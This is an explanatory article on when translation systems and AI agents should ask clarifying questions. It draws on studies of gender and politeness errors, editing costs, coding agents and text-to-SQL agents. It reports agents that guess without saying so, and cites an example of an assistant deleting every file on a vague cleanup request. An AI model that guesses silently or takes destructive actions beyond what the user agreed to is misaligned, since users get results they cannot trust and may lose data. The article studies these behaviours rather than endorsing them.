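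As of May 2026, DeepL's *Clarify* page still listed only English and German. DeepL's newer platform for businesses instead flags potential ambiguity for a company's language experts, who can judge the wording but may not know whether the lawyer is a woman. The person who wrote the text is more likely to know, and Clarify often asks that person.

### Do people want to be asked?

In *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates*, Sheets (2026) announced on 26 February that Google's Translate app would offer alternative wordings with advice on when to use each. Users can press an "understand" button for an explanation of the differences, or an "ask" button to ask a follow-up question, for instance about usage in a particular country. The feature started in the app in the US and India, with the web version to follow.

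This suits someone who already wonders whether a phrase is too casual. Like a setting chosen in advance, it's less useful to someone who doesn't know there is a choice, unless the alternatives happen to include both genders. Google's announcement emphasises tone and idioms and doesn't mention gender.

Some evidence suggests that people ignore tools for resolving ambiguity. *Logovista*, a rule-based English-to-Japanese system, let users mark the structure of a sentence and choose among possible translations of a word or phrase. *The Logovista English-Japanese Machine Translation System* (2026) reports that these tools worked but that users rarely used them and overwhelmingly preferred automatic translation, even when it was imperfect. The paper gives no counts, and marking sentence structure is far more work than saying whether a doctor is a man or a woman. Still, people may not use a feature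 just because it would improve their translation.

In *Interactive-Chain-Prompting* (2023), one language model translated into French and Spanish and asked questions of a second, which played the user and had the missing context. The questions reduced gender and formality bias in the translations, and the results improved further when a larger model gave the answers. But the simulated user always had the context and was available to answer, while a person may be in a hurry or not know. Whether a question is worth interrupting someone for also depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

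## What do wrong guesses cost, and what rule for ambiguous requests follows?

Answering a clarifying question and correcting a wrong guess both take a user's time. Researchers have measured error rates far more often than the time users lose, but one study timed people as they corrected wrong guesses.

### The work of correcting a translation

In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) had 88 people correct Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. Most were professional translators, and 14 were high school students. For each translation, one participant had to make the people in it women, and another had to make them men. Every participant did both kinds of edit, so the difference in effort comes from the gender rather than the sentence or the editor.

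The table shows the total time for 250 sentences and how many of them the participants changed.

| Sentences (Google Translate, 2024 study) | Time: feminine | Time: masculine | Changed: feminine | Changed: masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, English gives the gender | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 142 | 83 |
| Italian, speaker's gender open | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 226 | 58 |
| Italian, gender open in biographies | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 243 | 70 |
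| Spanish, gender open in biographies | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 242 | 93 |
| German, gender open in biographies | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 228 | 40 |
| Italian biographies, students | 2 h 8 min | 29 min | 242 | 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took a little over twice as long and needed about 3.2 times as many edits for the same amount of text. (The paper's introduction says four times, but its averages give the lower figure.) The gap was smallest where the English specified the gender, but the feminine versions still took 36% longer there.

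Savoldi and colleagues also estimated what this would cost a customer. Some agencies charge more when a translation needs more editing. At typical rates, correcting 5,629 words of Italian would cost €202.63 for the feminine and €177.30 for the masculine. The €25 difference arises because the price rises at an edit rate of 10, and the feminine versions averaged 10.92. Slightly fewer edits would have made the prices equal, although the feminine versions would still have needed far more work. Other agencies charge by the word, so both versions cost the same and the translator does the extra work unpaid.

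Every sentence in the study mentions a person, so the gap would be smaller in ordinary text. But the figures are probably too low in another respect, because the participants knew both languages and had instructions to check gender. A woman who can't read Italian would spend no time correcting the masculine forms in her CV, and an employer would read them.

Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for measuring editing effort directly. Savoldi and colleagues compared the gender gap in BLEU with the gender gap in editing effort, sentence by sentence, and found correlations of only −0.19 for edits and −0.18 for time.

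### Errors that mislead the reader

A wrong guess can also mislead readers about the facts. Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026), in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, cite news reports of asylum applications that authorities rejected after a translation turned "I" into "we", which implied more than one applicant.

Their own experiment tested whether readers of a translation could still tell how many people the text was about. Four language models translated 360 short English texts into Arabic, Russian and Romanian. Each text was about one person, such as an architect who is happy to discuss "her" career. If "her" becomes "his" halfway through, the architect seems to be talking about somebody else's career. Native speakers counted the people in each translation.

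Readers counted the people in the text correctly for 87% to 89% of the translations by Gemma 3 12B (2025), the highest share for any model. EuroLLM 22B (2026) had the highest quality scores in all three languages, but readers counted correctly for 77% to 81% of its translations. Readers who made mistakes usually counted too many people, because the translation had switched a pronoun's gender or alternated between masculine and feminine nouns for the same person.

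There is much less evidence on the effects of choosing the wrong level of politeness. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) tested ten setups, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini and Google Translate, on 5,624 film-subtitle scenarios in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. Each scenario had a checklist of about 16 yes-or-no requirements covering meaning, intent and tone, and social fit (including politeness). All ten setups did best on meaning, worse on intent and tone, and worst on social fit.

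An Indonesian line about being unable to change the past needed a warm tone. Google Translate's Korean version was so cold that it met only 2 of 23 requirements, but its CometKiwi quality score was in the top quarter.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the checklists, judged the results and was one of the systems under test, so its own score may be biased. Language models also played the people in the conversations. The study therefore shows that translations often miss the appropriate tone, but not how often real listeners take offence.

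Mohammed and colleagues looked for practical consequences by having copies of Gemma 4 31B (2026) play *Diplomacy*, a strategy game in which players negotiate before they move. Some players used English and others German, French or Arabic, with a translation system between them. Translation from German often made messages more formal. This correlated with slightly fewer failed moves, but the correlation was not statistically significant. Translations that turned "disarmament" into "armament" correlated with significantly more failed moves. Because the players were language models, the game can't be used to measure hurt feelings either.

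### When is a question worth asking?

Let p be the chance that a guess is wrong, C the cost of a wrong guess and q the cost of asking. Guessing loses p × C on average, and asking loses q. Asking therefore pays when:

p × C > q

Suppose a guess has a 25% chance of being wrong and asking a question carries a penalty of 1. If the penalty for a wrong guess is 10, guessing has an average penalty of 2.5, so the system should ask. If the penalty for a wrong guess is 2, the average is only 0.5, so the system should guess. Asking becomes the better choice when the chance of error exceeds 10% in the first case and 50% in the second.

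This is a simple case of a more general formula, which Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use for image generation:

value of a question = expected value of the best result after the answer − expected value of the best result now

For a choice between two forms, a reliable answer removes the loss of p × C, so the question is worth p × C before subtracting the cost of asking. The general formula also covers questions whose answers don't help much. For example, in a requested picture of a family having breakfast, the type of wood in the table hardly matters unless the picture is for a furniture catalogue. A question is also worth less if the user may not know the answer. In the example with an error cost of 10, if only 30% of users know whether the doctor is a woman, the question is worth 0.75 instead of 2.5,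 which is less than the cost of asking.

The editing times from *What the Harm?* allow a rough comparison of guessing and asking. For the Italian biographies with open gender, professionals spent about 38 seconds per sentence on feminine versions and 14 on masculine ones. A masculine default therefore adds about 24 seconds of editing per sentence when the person is a woman. Suppose the person is a woman in 25% of cases, and answering a question takes 5 seconds. For a single sentence, guessing adds 6 seconds on average, almost the same as asking. For a ten-sentence biography, it adds 60 seconds, while one question still takes 5 if the system applies the answer throughout. Grouping related questions, as DeepL's Clarify does, can therefore matter as much as choosing them well.

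The hardest number to obtain is p. A model's confidence is an unreliable estimate of it when the model has a strong default. It is safer to check first whether the text contains any evidence, and to use the model's confidence only as a supplement.

### What the average hides

A default that is right for 75% of people has an average error rate of 25%. If people are translating texts about themselves, all the errors fall on the same quarter of them, for whom the default is wrong every time.

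In this example, 100 people each translate ten texts about themselves, and the default form suits 75 of them. Each wrong form adds 2 penalty points, and each question adds 1.

| Policy | Loss for each of the 75 | Loss for each of the 25 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the default | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Choose at random each time | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ask every time | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ask once and remember | 1 | 1 | 1 |

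On average, using the default works better than always asking. A developer who looked only at the average would keep the default, even though 25 people would bear the entire loss. The editing study found a burden almost as uneven for the Italian biographies, where professionals had to change 243 of 250 sentences to make them feminine but only 70 to make them masculine.

People disagree about whether to minimise the total burden of wrong guesses and questions or to keep it from always falling on the same people. Those who care only about the total would choose the default over repeated questions, while those who object to burdening the same people every time would accept a higher average to avoid it. Asking once satisfies both, but it works only for facts that stay the same, such as the user's own gender. The next text may mention a different doctor or address a stranger as "you".

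### Comparing the possible rules

Asking and guessing are not the only options. The table compares five rules that a system could follow.

| Rule | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the evidence | The text or situation settles the detail | Weak clues, such as an occupation, lead to stereotyped choices |
| Stay neutral | The language has a natural neutral wording | The result can be stiff, and politeness is hard to avoid |
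| Disclose the assumption | The user can easily correct a mistake | Users may overlook the note |
| Ask | Mistakes are costly or repeated, and the user knows the answer | It interrupts people |
| Use a stated default | Mistakes are cheap, or nobody is available to answer | It is wrong for the same people every time |

Telling users what the system assumed can work about as well as asking them, if enough of them read the note. In the example where an uncorrected error has a loss of 10, suppose that reading a note such as "This assumes the doctor is a man" adds a loss of 0.2 and correcting a mistake adds 3. The average loss is 0.2 + 0.25 × 3 = 0.95, slightly less than the loss of 1 for asking. If half of the users overlook the note, the average loss rises to about 1.8, and asking is clearly better.

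These trade-offs suggest an order for the rules. A system should look for evidence first, because asking about something the text already makes clear wastes the user's time. If there is none, neutral wording avoids the error for everyone, provided it sounds natural and keeps the meaning. If no such wording exists, the system should ask when the expected harm of a wrong guess outweighs the inconvenience of a question, and it should count the repeated harm to people whom the default never suits. Otherwise it can choose a form and explain the choice in plain words. When there is nobody to ask, for instance when a company translates thousands of product reviews overnight, the system can fall back on a stated default.

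This order comes from reasoning about costs. A proper test would compare the rules on real users of a translation service.

### Do coding agents ask?

Programmers also leave out details when they describe a problem to an AI agent, a system that can edit files and run commands by itself. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 500 real software issues that human reviewers had judged complete. GPT-4o (2024) shortened each issue by removing details such as code and error messages. It also played a simulated user who had the full text, and the coding agent could ask this user questions.

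When the instructions required agents to ask questions, asking raised the share of shortened issues they solved by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issues, while Llama 3.1 70B (2024) reached 54%.

The agents almost never asked unless the instructions mentioned asking. In a separate test, the researchers gave them a mix of complete and shortened issues. One version of the instructions said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and another stressed that questions were critical to success. A good agent would ask about all the shortened issues and none of the complete ones.

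| Agent | Mild prompt: asked about shortened issues | Mild prompt: asked about complete issues | Strong prompt: asked about shortened issues | Strong prompt: asked about complete issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (2024) | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 (2024) | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder (2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
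| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |

The same instruction affected the models very differently. It made Claude Sonnet 4 more accurate, while Llama 3.1 asked about everything. DeepSeek-V2 asked less when the prompt encouraged questions more strongly. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it is about as good at programming as Claude Sonnet 4, so a model that can do a task evidently can't always detect that the task is incomplete.

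The models also asked different kinds of questions. The two Claude Sonnet models explored the code first, then asked about four questions per issue, only about what they couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder, when forced to ask, used six questions and got only slightly more information. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that the user didn't know. These results support looking for evidence before asking.

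The shortened issues were vaguer than most real ones, and a simulated user never gets annoyed, so the gains from asking may be smaller in practice. All of these models also have newer successors.

### Right answers by luck

A more recent study, *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. It examined text-to-SQL, in which a system turns an ordinary request into a database query. For example, "Rank the products" is underspecified because it leaves out the ranking criterion and the direction.

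The researchers called a correct result a grounded success if the agent had asked about every ambiguity that annotators had marked in the request, and an ungrounded success if it had guessed about at least one. They called a wrong result after such a guess a silent failure.

On 171 tasks with an average of 3.6 ambiguities each, the agent was right 22.8% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 74.3% when it could ask questions. But that 74.3% includes 40.4% in which the agent made at least one unverified assumption, so only 33.9% of the results were both right and grounded. A translation system that defaults to the masculine is right in the same way when the doctor happens to be a man.

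Forcing the agent to ask more questions raised its accuracy from 64.9% with two questions to 88.9% with ten. But the extra questions became less and less useful. When it asked ten, an average of 2.9 were about unimportant details and 1.8 had no answer in the task.

When Li and colleagues had the agent plan its questions first, it often left some unasked. It planned 4.1 on average and asked 3.3, because its confidence rose after a few answers and it started writing the query. Their solution, PlanPool, keeps the planned questions in a separate list. The agent can add questions or deliberately drop them, but it can't submit its answer until the list is empty.

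| Results for Claude Opus 4.8 | Correct | Grounded success | Ungrounded success | Silent failure | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller test, ordinary agent | 74.3% | 33.9% | 40.4% | 17.0% | 2.3 |
| Smaller test, PlanPool | 81.3% | 49.1% | 32.2% | 8.2% | 4.2 |
| Larger test, ordinary agent | 67.1% | 31.6% | 35.6% | 19.1% | 2.0 |
| Larger test, PlanPool | 67.1% | 48.0% | 19.1% | 8.4% | 3.6 |

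On the larger test of 225 tasks, PlanPool asked 1.6 questions per task and did not change the share of correct answers. Accuracy alone doesn't capture its benefit, which was to replace many lucky successes with grounded ones.

Both tests include only tasks that the agent could solve once it had all the missing information, so the percentages don't describe database requests in general. The same model also played the user. A correct guess doesn't harm the current user, even if it was lucky, so the case for asking extra questions depends on how often a similar request has a different meaning.

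### Learning which question to ask

If users will answer only a few questions, the system has to pick the most valuable ones. Pranav M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B (2025) to do this. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details, and had the model question a simulated user before writing its own description. The reward was the share of hidden details the model recovered.

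When allowed one question per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. Without questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8% and the trained model 13.6%. So the training taught the model to ask better questions without improving its guesses.

The researchers then had 76 people describe a photograph so that an image generator could recreate it. Participants could stop answering questions whenever they liked. With the trained model, they answered 2.8 questions per picture on average instead of 4.9, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. Their pictures were also slightly closer to the originals. The questions were about 21 words longer, so people read and wrote more for each one.

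In the study with people, both models asked a question at every turn until the participant stopped, so it tests how well they choose questions, not how well they decide when to ask. In the simulations, models that could decide when to stop did so too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details than when they had to ask a fixed number of questions. This resembles the abandoned plans in the database study. The human participants could also find every answer in the photograph in front of them, which someone with only a vague idea of what they want can't do.

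### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. The February 2025 version includes the rule "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" (thezvi, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*), which combines two of the five rules above. It is only a guideline, the lowest of the Model Spec's levels of authority, so a developer's or user's instructions take precedence. For example, a company could tell its translation assistant never to ask clarifying questions.

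In September 2025, OpenAI added rules for agents, according to its *Model Release Notes*. An agent should stay within a scope of action that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and should prefer reversible steps. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask "as appropriate". OpenAI's summary of its 18 August 2026 update to the Model Spec mentions no change to the guidance on asking.

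OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, written for a model that the company has since replaced, gives developers more specific advice. It suggests instructing the model to point out when a question is ambiguous, then either ask one to three precise questions or present two or three plausible interpretations with labelled assumptions. For translation, the second option would mean showing alternative translations.

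In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to find the most plausible interpretation of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal, and to ask for clarification when the request is genuinely ambiguous. Waiting for a reply can waste a lot of time on long tasks that Claude carries out alone, so Anthropic suggests that Claude find a way to ask while continuing to work, or make its choices clear and reversible. It considers a pause most worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

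Both companies consider how serious a mistake would be, as the calculation does. But neither "appropriate" nor "genuine" sets a threshold, so the model has to judge each case. The companies are also describing how they intend models to behave, but in the coding and database studies, some Claude models often made assumptions without asking.

### Where the comparison with translation breaks down

Much of the experience with translation applies to other ambiguous requests, including the calculation about wrong guesses. A fluent result can hide a choice the user never made, and lucky guesses can contribute to a good score.

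The biggest difference is the number of possible questions. Spanish grammar requires a translator of "Are you tired?" to settle only number, politeness and gender. A developer can list these choices in advance and check for each one, as Měchura did with handwritten rules. Nobody could list every choice in a picture of a family having breakfast, such as the food, the light, the ages of the children and the wood of the table, and most of these questions would not be worth asking.

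With an open-ended request, the system also has to recognize that another interpretation exists. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model with information about only the later film has no basis for requesting clarification, and its answer will sound as confident as if there were only one film. In tests on ambiguous questions, larger models could identify more of the possible answers, but even the best identified far fewer than existed. Some translation choices have the same problem. The small models that couldn't distinguish the Farsi words for "date" would have had no basis for a question about ripeness.

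A programmer can run tests on an agent's code, which will catch some wrong assumptions. Someone who can't read Spanish has no comparable test for *cansado*, so disclosing the choice matters more in translation. But a user who learns of the error before sending the text can translate it again, while files that an agent deleted by mistake may be impossible to restore.

These differences affect how developers can enforce a rule about asking for clarification. For gender and politeness, a separate program can check every translation against a fixed list of choices, whether or not the model noticed them. PlanPool uses a similar check for database requests, but the agent writes the list itself, so the list leaves out any ambiguity the agent didn't think of.
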